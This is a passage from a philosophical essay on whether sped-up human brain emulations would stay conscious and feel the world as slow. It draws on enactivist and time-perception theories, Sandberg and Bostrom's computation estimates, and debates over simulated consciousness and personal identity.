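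Barandiaran reports Francisco Varela's calculation that a signal can make three to five round trips between the brain's hemispheres while a visual percept forms. Each round trip takes about 40 milliseconds, and the percept takes 100 to 200 milliseconds. If one round of feedback through the hand and the world takes 200 milliseconds, as in the earlier examples, the percept has formed by the time the result of a movement arrives. Barandiaran uses the figures to argue that coordination across the whole brain constitutes experience, but they fit Clark's view equally well.

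Clark acknowledges that the argument is only as strong as the theories of precise timing it relies on, which is why his subtitle includes "(Probably)". If slowness alone ruled a process out of the basis of experience, it would also rule out chemicals such as noradrenaline, which alter the activity of large parts of the brain over seconds, and few people would accept that. Clark accepts that slow hand gestures can be part of the machinery of reasoning, so his argument requires consciousness, unlike reasoning, to need fast coordination.

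The philosopher Dave Ward replied in 2012 that Clark had mistaken the kind of claim enactivists were making. Clark treats enactivism as a hypothesis about which physical parts produce experience, so he can test it by asking whether muscles are fast enough. Enactivists begin with a claim about what a person does, such as looking at a cup and following it as it falls. On this view, as Loughlin puts it, experience belongs to the whole person. If seeing is an activity that includes the cup, then the cup is part of what makes seeing possible, however slow it is. But Clark can accept this as a description of seeing and deny that it describes experience, since a person can apparently follow a falling cup in a dream.

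Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, object that in arguments like Clark's, only what is present at one moment counts as part of an experience, and everything earlier is mere background cause. They argue that some experiences are made up of what happens over time, such as the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture, which goes missing in culture shock. A traveller's brain changes very little on the flight, yet the feeling is gone on arrival. This shows that the present surroundings matter, but Clark could say that they matter by sending the brain unfamiliar signals.

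### The same arguments with a faster brain

Clark's argument gets stronger as k rises. At k = 1,000, a percept that needs 100 to 200 milliseconds of brain time forms in 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds of clock time, so 1,000 to 2,000 percepts fit into a single round of feedback through an ordinary body. If the body is already too slow to be part of the machinery of experience, it is now a thousand times slower relative to the brain. On Clark's view, all of that machinery lies in the brain, so all of it speeds up.

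The fast mind may still lose some experiences. Clark accepts that some may arise only when the body and the world drive the brain in a particular way. At k = 1,000, rolling a sip of wine over the tongue for two seconds takes 33 subjective minutes, and a brain that receives signals that slowly will not go through the same states as an ordinary drinker's. So Clark should expect the fast mind to remain conscious but miss the ordinary taste of wine. On his view, engineers could restore the taste by sending the right signals to the brain at the right speed. Someone who takes Noë's suggestion literally would say that restoring it requires wine and a tongue that are fast enough.

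He also limits his conclusion to "standard human agents circa 2009". He writes that a sufficiently fast direct connection between a brain and a machine might let the physical basis of experience spread beyond the skull. An emulation could have such a connection from the start, since its engineers needn't route everything through heavy limbs. The body's slowness would then no longer be a reason to think that the physical basis of the emulation's experience lies entirely within the model of its brain.

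Ward's reply, by contrast, implies that if an experience of seeing is the activity of following the cup, then the fast mind is doing something different from an ordinary onlooker, more like watching a glacier than watching a fall.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's example involves a much longer stretch of time than a percept. People come to feel at home in a place through years of dealing with its customs and with one another. A mind at k = 1,000 would have far more time to think about its neighbours than they would have to think about it, but a greeting exchanged every morning would come only once every two years and nine months or so by its own clock.

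## Would the ordinary world feel slow to a faster mind?

A neighbour's "good morning" that comes once every two years and nine months could trouble a fast mind in two ways. Its experience of her might be thin or missing, as some enactivists would expect. Or it might experience her clearly but find her maddeningly slow, much as we still see a goal when it is replayed in slow motion. The two problems partly exclude each other, because nothing can seem slow to someone who doesn't experience it.

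On one reading of radical enactivism, the pace of experience matches the pace of interaction with the world. A cup would then seem to take about as long to fall to a fast mind as it does to us, however many steps that mind's brain ran during the fall. So to say whether the world would feel slow to a faster mind, we first need to know what determines how fast events seem to happen.

### Felt and judged duration

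In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) separates felt duration from judged duration, which is what someone believes about how much time has passed. If a person is in pain for six minutes and always believes that it was five, her belief does not reduce her pain. A fast mind with a clock would likewise know that the cup fell in 0.4 seconds, however long the fall felt.

Mogensen cites studies in which people said how quickly time seemed to be passing and also estimated the length of a sound. The two answers were unrelated for sounds of up to half a minute, but they were related for longer ones. Unfortunately, almost all the published psychology measures people's estimates of duration.

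Judging something slow also requires a comparison. A new emulation would remember life at k = 1 and could compare the cup with cups it saw then. An emulation that had always run at k = 1,000 would have nothing to compare it with. Mogensen points out that a mind perceiving the world in its normal way presumably finds time neither fast nor slow. He suggests working out what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, then asking whether some other kind of mind always has more of whatever changes. Philosophers disagree about what that is.

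### What one could do in the time

The philosopher Simon Prosser answers in terms of action in chapter 4 of *Experiencing Time* (2016). He holds that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that experiences of duration represent relations between a subject and her surroundings that concern what she can do. His example of such a relation, in *Replies to Deng, Lee, and Skow*, is having too little time left to prepare for an exam, though the relations we experience are more general ones of the same kind. A minute might mean to an ordinary person what two minutes mean to a counterpart who is the same except that his internal processes run at half the rate (k = 0.5). Both go through one minute of subjective time.

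Michaelian (2018), in a review of *Experiencing Time*, compares these relations to what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, the opportunities for action that surroundings offer an animal. Michaelian gives the example of someone who becomes more alert. Her possibilities for interacting with her surroundings change, so time seems to pass at a different rate.

A rough calculation shows what this implies for fast minds. Suppose that catching a cup takes p seconds of brain time to decide and m seconds for the arm to move. During a fall of D seconds, the number of catches a person could make is

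D ÷ (p/k + m)

if only her brain is fast. With D = 0.4 and p = m = 0.2, an ordinary person gets exactly one catch. If her arm is fast too, m also shrinks by k, and in a matched world so does D. The numbers are invented, and a count of catches is much cruder than anything Prosser proposes, but it separates the three cases.

| Case, with k = 1,000 | Catches possible during the fall | Decisions possible during the fall |
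|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 1 | 2 |
| Fast mind, ordinary body, ordinary world | just under 2 | 2,000 |
| Fast mind, fast body, ordinary world | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Matched world | 1 | 2 |

The answer is clearest in the matched world, where the mind can do exactly as much about the falling cup as we can, so nothing should seem slow. It is almost as clear for a fast mind with a fast body in an ordinary world. That mind would have time for a thousand catches before the cup landed, so the cup should seem to hang in the air.

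With an ordinary body, how slow the fall seems depends on what counts as an action. If only bodily movements count, the fall should seem at most twice as slow as it does to us, however fast the brain, because the arm still takes 0.2 seconds. But the same mind would think for nearly seven subjective minutes while the cup fell, and it's hard to believe that the cup would seem to drop at close to its usual speed. If decisions and shifts of attention also count, the fall should seem very slow, and the arm reaching for the cup should seem equally slow.

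In *Explaining away temporal flow*, Lee (2017) says Prosser thinks that someone built like a human but with uniformly faster processing would experience the world in slow motion. That fits the second reading better, at least if the faster processing does not extend to the muscles.

The virtual reality study by Rietzler and colleagues offers some support for the idea that our sense of time is tied to action. Players gave shorter estimates of the game's length when it slowed their own visible movements, but not when it slowed only the world. However, the idea is about how events feel as they happen, and the players gave their estimates afterwards.

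### Counting actions

The narrow reading looks worse for people who can't act at all. A completely paralysed person can't catch anything, either in the time a cup takes to fall or in a whole afternoon. If felt rate depended only on possible movements, she should feel no difference between the two. Yet the anaesthetist paralysed by curare could follow what people said around him, and following speech requires some sense of its timing.

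Prosser can account for paralysis, since Lee describes Prosser's view as being about what durations mean for behaviour or cognition. A paralysed person can still attend, recognise and decide, and can do more of this in a longer interval. But this defence makes action in the ordinary sense much less important, and it implies that a fast mind with no body could find things slow.

Lee does not raise paralysis in his response to the book. Skow (2017), in *Some thoughts on Experiencing Time*, objects to other parts of the book, such as its discussion of whether anything could detect the passage of time and whether we experience objects as wholly present at each moment. Lee has two objections to the account of duration that matter for fast minds.

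Lee first argues that Prosser's account is circular. On an imaginary "Slow Earth", everything runs slower than here, including your twin's brain. Your twin's experience of a clap there is just like your experience of a clap here, and both of you perceive correctly. The two claps last different numbers of seconds, so the experiences can't simply represent a number of seconds. Prosser says they represent the same relation between the event and the subject. Lee suspects this relation amounts to "the length of time that causes this kind of inner state", where the inner state is the experience itself. If so, Prosser can't explain what the experience is like by saying what it represents.

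Prosser replies that the relations can be specified without mentioning experience. A student can be short of time to prepare for an exam without thinking about the exam. The reply seems right about exams, but it is less clear that every felt difference, say between a 400-millisecond tone and a 500-millisecond one, corresponds to a difference in what the subject could do.

Lee's second objection concerns measurement. Prosser measures subjective time in "A-seconds", which last a different number of physical seconds for an ordinary person than for someone with a faster brain. Lee asks why differences in what we can do should add up to a scale on which one duration feels twice as long as another. A fast mind with an ordinary arm has time for two catches during a fall instead of one, but it might also have time for ten blinks or a thousandth of a walk to the shops. Because each action has its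 own ratio of thinking to moving, each would give a different answer to how much slower the world seems. Lee doubts that Prosser can get a scale without appealing to the rate of some process inside the subject.

### The pace of thought

Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, makes that appeal. He starts from the natural assumption that our experience of an event lasts as long as the event seems to last. This is hard to reconcile with reports from people in mortal danger, who often say that time slowed down. If a climber falls for one second and the fall seems to take ten, her experience would apparently have to continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground.

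Phillips avoids this by arguing that we perceive how long things take only relative to one another, and that these things include our own thinking, imagining and remembering, which are always going on. On this view, the climber does an unusually large amount of thinking during the one-second fall, and so perceives the fall as lasting as long as all that thinking.

He draws on interviews that Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti conducted with survivors of accidents and other dangers. Among those who had believed they were about to die, 78% reported that time passed differently, nearly always more slowly, and 68% reported faster thoughts. One driver felt that his car took five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Another person's thoughts sped up so much that "my movements, in relation to them, seemed extremely slow".

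That person comes closest of anyone in this evidence to being a fast mind in an ordinary body. If the report is accurate, an ordinary body doesn't stop the world from seeming slow, and the body seems slow too.

These people often said both that the world had slowed and that their minds had sped up. If they perceived durations absolutely, one of the two would have been enough. Phillips thinks people estimate absolute durations by comparing what they perceive with a remembered standard, and they have two available. One is how much thinking usually fits into a second, and by that standard the world has slowed. The other is how much usually happens in the world in a second, and by that standard the mind has sped up.

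A new emulation would bring both standards with it. At k = 1,000, it could describe the cup as falling slowly or itself as thinking quickly, and on reflection it would know that the second description was true. After subjective years at that speed, its standards would presumably change, and neither description would come naturally. But it would still have seven minutes of thought during each fall, and on Phillips's view it would experience the fall as lasting that long.

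In 2012 the philosopher Valtteri Arstila gave an explanation similar to Phillips's of why time seems to slow down in accidents. Both think that the mind speeds up. As Mogensen describes them, Phillips thinks we are directly aware of our thoughts, while Arstila thinks we notice our speed by finding that we can shift attention, start new actions and respond to events more often than usual. A fast mind with an ordinary body would get mixed evidence of this kind, because it could shift attention and send a command to its arm almost instantly but would then have to wait for the arm to move.

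Phillips points out that Arstila treats emergencies as a special case and explains most other judgements of time by an internal clock, a mechanism in the brain that keeps count. This disagreement matters less for emulations than for people, because an internal clock in an emulation would run k times faster, along with thoughts and shifts of attention. If felt rate depends on some process in the brain, a uniform speed-up multiplies the felt rate by k, whichever process that is.

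It also avoids a problem that Mogensen raises for Phillips. Nobody knows how to measure an "amount" of thinking, and comparing the amount a human does with the amount a very different creature does may be like comparing the charge flowing through a wire with the water flowing through a pipe. An emulation thinks the same way as the person it came from, so we can say that it thinks k times faster without a unit of thought.

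### What the free-fall study tested

One weakness of the evidence from accidents is that people gave it afterwards. Fear may lay down more memories, so that the event seems longer when they look back. In 2007, Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman tested this by having volunteers drop from a high platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast to read at rest (described in Lee's 2013 draft paper, *Subjective Duration*). The researchers reasoned that if time really slowed during a fall, the volunteers would see in finer temporal detail and be able to read the display. The volunteers did no better than usual, although they judged that their own falls had lasted much longer than other people's. Stetson and colleagues concluded that the slowing happens in memory, not in perception.

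Phillips objects that they assumed that perceived duration depends on how finely the senses resolve events. Time could seem slow because thoughts race, without vision getting any sharper. That seems right, so the result is equally compatible with a trick of memory and with faster thinking. Phillips also cites a 1961 experiment by Langer and colleagues that collected answers during the frightening event. They moved people towards or away from a precipice and had them estimate an interval of five seconds. Those moving towards the edge thought it was over after 3.37 seconds, and those moving away after 4.22. Later memory can't have distorted these estimates, but they are still judgements, and the difference is far smaller than survivors of accidents describe.

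The free-fall result doesn't apply to an emulation, whose visual system speeds up with everything else. The volunteers' visual systems ran at the usual speed, whatever happened to their thoughts. By Mogensen's figure, people see a light that flickers about 60 times a second as steady. If that limit comes entirely from processing in the brain, an emulation at k = 4 with a fast enough camera would still see flicker at up to 240 cycles a second, and could easily read the display in the free-fall study. At k = 1,000, a light flickering 60 times a second would seem to flash once every 17 subjective seconds.

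To a fast enough mind, the world would look still rather than slow. Lee mentions the stars, whose motion across the night sky we can't see. A cup that falls about 80 centimetres in 0.4 seconds covers, on average, about 2 millimetres per subjective second at k = 1,000, which is slow but visible. At k = 1,000,000 it covers about 7 millimetres per subjective hour. A mind at that speed would have to infer that the cup was falling, as we infer that the hour hand of a clock is moving.

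### Speeding up everything at once

On Phillips's account, as on Prosser's, nothing feels slow in a world whose pace matches the mind's. Phillips discusses the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's "Speeded-Up Earth", where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Peacocke used the case to argue that a man on Earth and his double there experience duration differently. Phillips holds that their experience of duration is exactly the same, because the same amount of thought accompanies each event.

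Phillips credits Lee with warning that gradual changes need more careful thought. Suppose someone stays awake while her brain, body and surroundings slowly accelerate together. If the rate is k(t) at time t, we can measure subjective time by integrating k(t) over clock time, and the earlier rescaling result still holds. Her brain goes through the same states in the same order as it would have at a steady speed, so she never notices the change and later remembers an ordinary day. Someone who thinks we perceive durations absolutely has to say that her experience still changed, in a way that could never affect what she thought or said.

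### Does an hour of experience have a felt length?

Lee's draft is mainly about how long an hour feels, which is a separate question from how slow a cup looks. He asks us to choose between two one-hour sessions of equally intense pain. In one, the brain runs at its ordinary speed. In the other, its neural processing runs twice as fast (k = 2), so the hour will in some sense be just like two ordinary hours. Intuitively, we should choose the ordinary session. The obvious reason is that the fast hour contains more pain, because pain has a built-in felt length that the clock doesn't measure.

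Lee thinks there is no such built-in length, partly because of an illusion. When one item in a series differs from the rest, such as a red circle among black ones, it seems to last longer than it does. If experience had a single built-in measure, stretching that measure should make everything experienced at that moment seem to last longer. But Pariyadath and Eagleman found in 2007 that an odd sound doesn't make a light flickering at the same time seem to flicker more slowly.

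Lee also rejects defining felt length by how much information passes through experience. Hearing separates events in time much more finely than vision does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly when we listen. Closing our eyes greatly reduces the flow of information, but time doesn't seem to speed up. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme makes a related proposal that experience comes in discrete frames and an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. A fast mind would presumably get k times as many frames. Lee would reply that a count of anything affects how long an event feels only if something in the brain uses that count to keep time.

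His main argument depends on a theory of how we experience time. He thinks that when we hear one note follow another, a single brief experience, which he calls an atom, presents both notes and their order. Each atom can present an event as long or short, but an hour of experience is only a series of atoms, with no feel of its own beyond theirs. Each moment t in an hour of pain on the doubled brain matches moment 2t in two hours of pain on an ordinary one, with the same intensity. But we can also match five minutes of an ordinary person's steady pain with fifteen minutes of it, pairing t with 3t. If the moments are all alike and the clock doesn't matter to how pain feels, neither session feels longer in itself. The sessions differ in how long the pain seems when the sufferer looks back on it.

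Lee admits this is hard to accept. Making someone misremember a long pain as short doesn't seem to make the pain any better, and a person might have no impression of how long it lasted. He accepts these consequences because he finds the theory of atoms convincing. Others, including the philosopher Barry Dainton, reject it. Dainton thinks hearing a melody has the hearing of each note as a real part. Someone who takes that view can keep a built-in measure, so Lee's conclusion depends on the theory of atoms. If he is right, we can't work out how much a fast mind suffers just by multiplying by k.

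Even so, the world could still seem slow to a faster mind. Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, named for how time passes for them. A one-second event is for Slowly what a two-second event is for Quickly, perhaps because Slowly's internal processes run faster, which would make Slowly the faster mind. Lee thinks both could perceive the world accurately and still differ in how long a half-second tone appears to last, because their atoms would present it differently.

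A mind at k = 1,000 could watch the cup creep towards the floor even if there were no fact about how many times longer than ours its afternoon felt. In a matched world the cup would appear to fall at normal speed, and the mind would have just as many thoughts per clock hour as before. How slow things look therefore depends on the match between a mind and its surroundings, and we can infer very little from it about how much experience the mind is having.

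## Would a virtual world running at the same speed restore the coupling?

A virtual room running at the mind's speed would make the cup look normal again. But it might not restore what enactivists think a mind needs, because the room, the cup and the hand reaching for it would all be parts of a computer program. Several objections to virtual worlds don't depend on speed and would apply equally to an emulation running at k = 1.

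### What has to keep pace

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation among three programs. One runs the brain. The body simulator turns nerve signals into movements, turns the effects of those movements into sensations, and keeps track of the body's condition. The environment simulator supplies objects, light and sound. A simulated body or environment is adequate if it gives the emulation enough of the right information to function, and convincing if it feels almost or exactly like the original.

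The body also supplies the brain with hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases, and the simulator would have to do the same. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to be relatively simple, because human metabolism involves only about 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and most of them change over seconds or longer. In a matched world, this chemistry would speed up too. At k = 1,000, an emulation that ate every five subjective hours would get hungry every 18 seconds of clock time.

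Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, give a reason to care more about this inner regulation than about the scenery. They distinguish being conscious of something in particular, such as a face, from being conscious at all. Particular perceptions come and go quickly, but being awake is a slowly changing background state that depends on deep parts of the brain that regulate the body and are regulated by it. They use this distinction against Clark, whose argument from the body's slowness applies only to the quick perceptions. If they are right, an emulation with detailed graphics but no simulated heartbeat could be worse off than one with a simulated heartbeat in a bare room.

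Controlling the body also requires a spinal cord, which has about 13.5 million neurons, some of which learn to help with standing and stepping. Copying the cord would take very few resources, but if engineers scanned only the brain and attached a generic cord, Sandberg and Bostrom think the emulation might need subjective months to learn to use it, with its body almost paralysed in the meantime. At k = 1,000 in a matched world, three subjective months would take a little over two hours of clock time. Practising the same movements with a body at ordinary speed would take 250 subjective years.

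To estimate the computation needed to simulate a body, Sandberg and Bostrom start from a published simulation of 30 arm muscles. Scaling it up to the body's 600 or so muscles gives about a hundred trillion calculations a second. They estimate that surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion, mostly for vision. One estimate they cite for realistic light, at 30 pictures a second, is 518 to 1,037 trillion. They think that is probably too high, because the program only has to calculate the light that reaches the retina, and needs fine detail only at the centre of gaze. Sound in a room two metres each way takes up to 16 trillion, and balance takes almost nothing.

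These figures assume k = 1. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a slower emulation needs proportionally less, so a faster one should need k times as much. The table uses 500 trillion for "several hundred trillion."

| What the computer runs | Calculations per second at k = 1 | At k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
| Surroundings, for all the senses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Brain, as a network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10²¹ |
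| Brain, with the electrical detail of each cell | 10²² | 10²⁵ |

Every row grows by the same factor, so at any speed the body and room need less than a tenth of one percent as much computation as the brain. That holds only if the brain must be simulated in at least this much detail. The least demanding brain model in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates treats neurons in groups and needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the body and room would add more than half as much again. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. It quotes the roadmap's range for the brain, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

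These totals leave out how quickly each picture must be finished. At k = 1,000, the program must produce 30,000 pictures per clock second, and each depends on where the eye moved after the last one, so adding computers helps only if each picture also gets finished sooner. The distance between computers is limited too. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a living brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that computers sharing the work of one brain must therefore sit within 300 kilometres of one another, even if their messages travel at the speed of light. At k = 1,000 the limit shrinks to 300 metres, and at k = 1,000,000 to 30 centimetres.

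Adding other people to the virtual world would take the most computation, because each one needs another brain emulation, which on the spiking-neuron estimate takes well over a thousand times as much computation as the body and room together. For conversation to work, they also have to run at roughly the same speed as the mind they are talking to. To a mind at k = 1,000, someone at k = 900 talks about a tenth more slowly, which is easy to put up with, but someone at k = 100 takes 30 subjective seconds to say a three-second sentence. Companions also have to be physically close, because two emulations at k = 1,000 on opposite sides of the Earth would wait at least 67 subjective seconds for each message to arrive.

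Sandberg and Bostrom think existing game software might already provide an adequate environment, and that a convincing one might be needed only for the long-term mental health of emulated people. At k = 1,000, however, ten subjective years pass in less than four days, so long-term mental health would soon matter.

### A vat that turns into a body

If engineers could build all this, then by the rescaling result, brain, body and room would go through the same states as they would at k = 1, only sooner. Every relation between movement and sensation would therefore survive, including those nobody tests. The program need not work out what the back of a jug looks like until the emulation walks around it. O'Regan and Noë's rules still hold as long as the program would produce the jug's handle when needed.

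Thompson and Cosmelli's argument about brains in vats seems to support the virtual world. They ask what someone would have to build to keep a living brain working normally outside its body. The brain would need fluid to float in and a pump to move something like blood. The supply would have to respond in detail to the brain's activity, because neurons that work harder need more blood locally. The brain largely generates its own activity, so no outside controller could run the supply on a fixed plan. The brain and the machinery would have to regulate each other, as a brain and a body do.

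The vat must also supply sensations that respond to the brain's commands to move its eyes and limbs, without upsetting the life support. A vat that does all this keeps itself going and controls its own dealings with the world. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that any vat good enough to sustain normal experience would be a substitute body, so the thought experiment doesn't show that a brain can do without a body.

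Only half of this argument applies to an emulation. A simulated neuron doesn't starve unless a programmer writes starvation into the model, so engineers don't need to simulate blood circulation. They do need to simulate something that responds to motor commands, such as a virtual body in a virtual room.

Thompson and Cosmelli say the brain in the vat needs sensory and motor systems that are "real (synthetic, not virtual)". Part of their reason is practical: they cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that calculating the right stimulation for every nerve fibre is beyond the fastest computer, and that there are far too many possibilities to store in advance. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of several hundred trillion calculations a second suggests that calculating the input as it is needed might be quite feasible. If it is, the practical reason for insisting on real equipment is much weaker.

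The remaining objection is that a body must deal with an actual world. Thompson and Cosmelli define a body by its organisation, not its material, so a virtual body might qualify if a virtual world counts as a world.

David Chalmers argues that it does. In *Reality+* (2022), he holds that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of patterns of data in a computer, and that they affect one another and the people who use them. On this view, an emulation that catches a virtual cup is interacting with something that exists, though it is not a physical cup, rather than hallucinating.

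Smart, in *Minds in the Matrix*, reports the philosopher Michael Wheeler's similar suggestion about the body: if a body is whatever does a body's job, a virtual creature can have one. Some robotics researchers have insisted that true intelligence requires the real world. Smart answers that the computing behind a virtual creature is as physical as anything else, and that no one has explained why intelligence should arise only in the surroundings we know.

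Chalmers's and Wheeler's arguments are enough for the sensorimotor theorist, because her theory concerns the relation between moving and sensing. A radical enactivist could accept that the virtual cup is real and still deny that doing a body's job is enough to make something a body. Someone who thinks only living things have experiences will want to know what the virtual body does to stay alive.

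### Does a simulated stomach digest?

Thompson and Cosmelli say that a brain that went through all its usual states without a body and a world would not be experiencing anything. They compare it to a stomach outside a body, which would not be digesting even if it went through all its usual states.

One objection to a virtual world matched to the mind's speed is that simulating a coupling isn't the same as having one. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether experience is more like digestion or addition. The virtual world could supply a simulated stomach with simulated food, but simulated digestion wouldn't nourish anyone. A simulated calculator, however, really does add numbers.

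Kanai and Ma (2026) set out what someone who compares consciousness to digestion would have to show in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They distinguish two ways a computer can relate to what it simulates. In an external simulation, the resemblance depends on an observer reading certain numbers as air pressure or a cell's voltage. In what they call intrinsic realization, the distinctions between the machine's states are its own, meaning that they affect what the machine does when something disturbs it, regardless of any observer.

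The coupling in a matched world seems to pass this test. Suppose an engineer changes the stored position of the virtual cup. A few steps later the numbers for the visual cortex change, then the command to the arm, and then the position of the cup again. This happens whether or not anyone interprets the numbers. The two equations for brain and world are true of the machine's memory, although no physical cup is falling. A recording would fail because changing the arm command would not change the next picture.

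Kanai and Ma's conclusion is conditional. If consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, then anything that has the organisation is conscious in the same way, whether people call it a simulation or not. They don't think the right outputs are enough. In earlier work they had treated two states x and y of a system as the same when

b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every input history w

where b_x(w) is the output the system gives if it starts in state x and then receives the inputs w. By that standard, a gigantic table listing the right response to every possible history would be equivalent to a brain. They now require the internal parts to respond to disturbances in the same way too.

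A history w is a sequence of inputs and contains no clock times, so running the emulation on a faster computer doesn't change its organisation. A mismatched world changes only which histories the emulation receives, such as thousands of nearly identical pictures of a cup. Anyone who accepts Kanai and Ma's condition therefore has no reason to treat the matched world at k = 1,000 differently from the same world at k = 1.

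Some theorists reject the condition. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal powers of a system's physical parts. Kanai and Ma report a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that, on this theory, an ordinary computer can reproduce everything another system does without having its experiences. The processor reads the numbers for the cup and writes the numbers for the brain, then does the reverse, so the cup and the brain physically affect each other only through the processor. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks the physical details of the coupling matter, but it applies at every speed.

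### Staying alive

Life-based enactivists object more specifically that an organism makes and repairs itself and an emulation doesn't. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, notes that these enactivists don't necessarily rule out digital consciousness. But they deny that consciousness could arise from the way a system processes information, so a faster or more detailed simulation would not help by itself.

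One reply is to simulate the metabolism as well, so that the model cells could rebuild their own model membranes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this would take about 10²⁵ calculations a second for the brain, ten million times the spiking-neuron figure. But the enactivist can object, as in the stomach example, that simulated self-repair does not repair anything.

Another reply is to give the emulation something to lose. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) describe what this involves in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, though they are interested in making artificial agents more robust and caring, not in whether such agents are conscious. They call an agent mortal if it can reach states where it can't continue and nobody outside will reset it. In many training simulators for AI, by contrast, an agent that "dies" starts again.

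By this definition, the emulation in the roadmap is not mortal, because Sandberg and Bostrom include backups among the services its software would provide. Engineers could leave the backups out, but doing that to a person to satisfy a theory would be grim, and the emulation would still depend on others for its upkeep.

The life-based objection already applies at k = 1, but speed makes it worse. An organism gets its food from the same world it perceives. An emulation would perceive a virtual room while depending on a power station, a cooling system and technicians, none of which the matched world speeds up. If a technician takes an hour to arrive and the machine keeps running, an emulation at k = 1,000 waits about six subjective weeks. Eating virtual food during that time would do nothing to keep it running. To look after itself as an organism does, it would have to deal with the slow physical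 world.

### Where the mind stops and the room begins

When one computer runs the brain, the body and the room, it is not obvious where the agent ends and its environment begins. A cell makes its own boundary by building a membrane. According to *An Enactivist Approach to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025), an organism's perception and movement are inseparable from its need to stay alive. This suggests that an emulation in a matched world can't simply sense and act without making a boundary of its own.

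Smart thinks it is easier to identify the boundaries of a mechanism in a virtual world than in nature. His example is a virtual spider that Krink and Vollrath built in 1998. The spider attaches a few threads, rests its legs on them, and uses its leg angles to decide where the next thread goes. Smart counts the threads as part of the mechanism that spins the web, even though they lie outside the spider. A biologist would need experiments to establish this about a real spider, but the designer of a virtual one already knows, because the designer sets the mechanism's boundaries.

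Smart allows an exception for evolved mechanisms, whose workings even an engineer has to discover. An emulation falls under this exception because engineers would write the virtual room but copy the brain, which nobody designed, from a person. The program labelled "brain" might therefore hold only part of the machinery of the emulation's mind.

In a mismatched world, only the brain speeds up, so it matters a great deal whether perceiving a cup includes the arm and the cup. In a matched world, the arm and the cup speed up too, whether or not they count as part of perceiving. The boundary problem is still real for anyone who thinks a mind must mark itself off from its surroundings, but it gives no reason to think a matched world is worse at k = 1,000 than at k = 1.

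Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a difference between virtual and living agents that is easier to fix. A living thing is part of its environment, so the environment can alter its senses, its limbs and the way it makes decisions. Simulated agents usually have features that nothing in their world can change. A virtual cup can bruise a virtual foot only if someone has programmed bruises. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest ways to let the environment affect agents more, such as making an agent find a resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or letting it grow and lose limbs. The roadmap's body simulator would help a little by letting hunger and pain reach the brain, but a virtual blow to the head would still leave the model of the brain undamaged.

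Keeping the programs separate would also let engineers unplug a simulated brain from its body while keeping its states the same, which Thompson and Cosmelli think nobody can do with a living brain. They doubt that a living brain would go through the same states twice even with the same input, because it is noisy and very sensitive to small differences. A computer can start from exactly the same state and repeat the same random numbers, so engineers could run the replayed afternoon as a real experiment, with no body or room in the second run.

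The emulation would describe its afternoon in the same words both times, so we could not tell from its reports whether living coupling adds something to experience.

### Is it the same person?

Cappuccio (2017), in *Mind-upload. The ultimate challenge to the embodied mind theory*, thinks critics of uploading focus on a secondary issue when they ask whether a computer could have experiences at all. Embodied theories imply that which individual mind someone is depends on the details of their physical makeup. Uploading treats a mind as a pattern that engineers can move from one machine to another, but Cappuccio objects that a pattern alone doesn't pick out one particular mind.

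This is a problem because engineers could start two emulations from the same scan in two virtual rooms. Both would have the same pattern at first, but they can't both be the one person whose brain the engineers scanned.

This objection depends on an embodied theory of who someone is, and Noë's claims about how people see don't settle that question. Speed doesn't affect the objection. Running one copy at k = 1,000 and the other at k = 1 would make their lives diverge sooner, but they would already be two minds. Even if Cappuccio is right, the fast emulation could be a new person with a rich experience of its room.

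### Colleagues, courts and telescopes

Some researchers want to use simulated people differently, by studying them to learn about real ones. In *Virtually Impossible*, Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues list five ways in which the two would have to match, and think engineers can't yet achieve any of them.

| What would have to match | Would a faithful emulation in a matched world have it? |
|---|---|
| The inner workings that produce behaviour | Yes, because it copies them from a brain. |
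| The surroundings and the senses | Only if the simulation covers every sense well. |
| The history of the species and the individual | Yes, up to the moment of the scan. |
| Social and cultural life | Only if other people run at its speed. |
| Institutions such as courts and laboratories | Only if whole institutions run at its speed. |

The second column is an inference, since Kugele and colleagues are not writing about emulations. To illustrate the inner workings, they compare a pocket watch with an image of it on a screen. A few lines of code can make the image's hands turn at the right rates, but the image won't run down if nobody winds it, and we can't use it to find out what a tighter spring would do. An emulation avoids this problem because its engineers copy the inner workings and not just the behavior they produce.

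The senses are harder to reproduce. Skin has four kinds of touch receptor, which together let us feel a smooth table or a rough rock, but most virtual worlds offer little besides sight. Kugele and colleagues say that even a tick, which finds its host by smell, warmth and touch, lives in a richer world than these. This matters most to sensorimotor theory, because an emulation without working touch would lack a whole family of sensorimotor contingencies, even at k = 1.

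Social life and institutions do depend on speed. Kugele and colleagues argue that a judge's brain doesn't reach a decision alone, because the decision depends on laws, precedents, lawyers and a jury. This is a constitutive claim about thinking, and people who believe that minds extend into the world will find it more convincing than those who don't. At k = 1, an emulated judge could hear the witnesses and give her ruling from a screen in an ordinary court, so she wouldn't need a virtual one.

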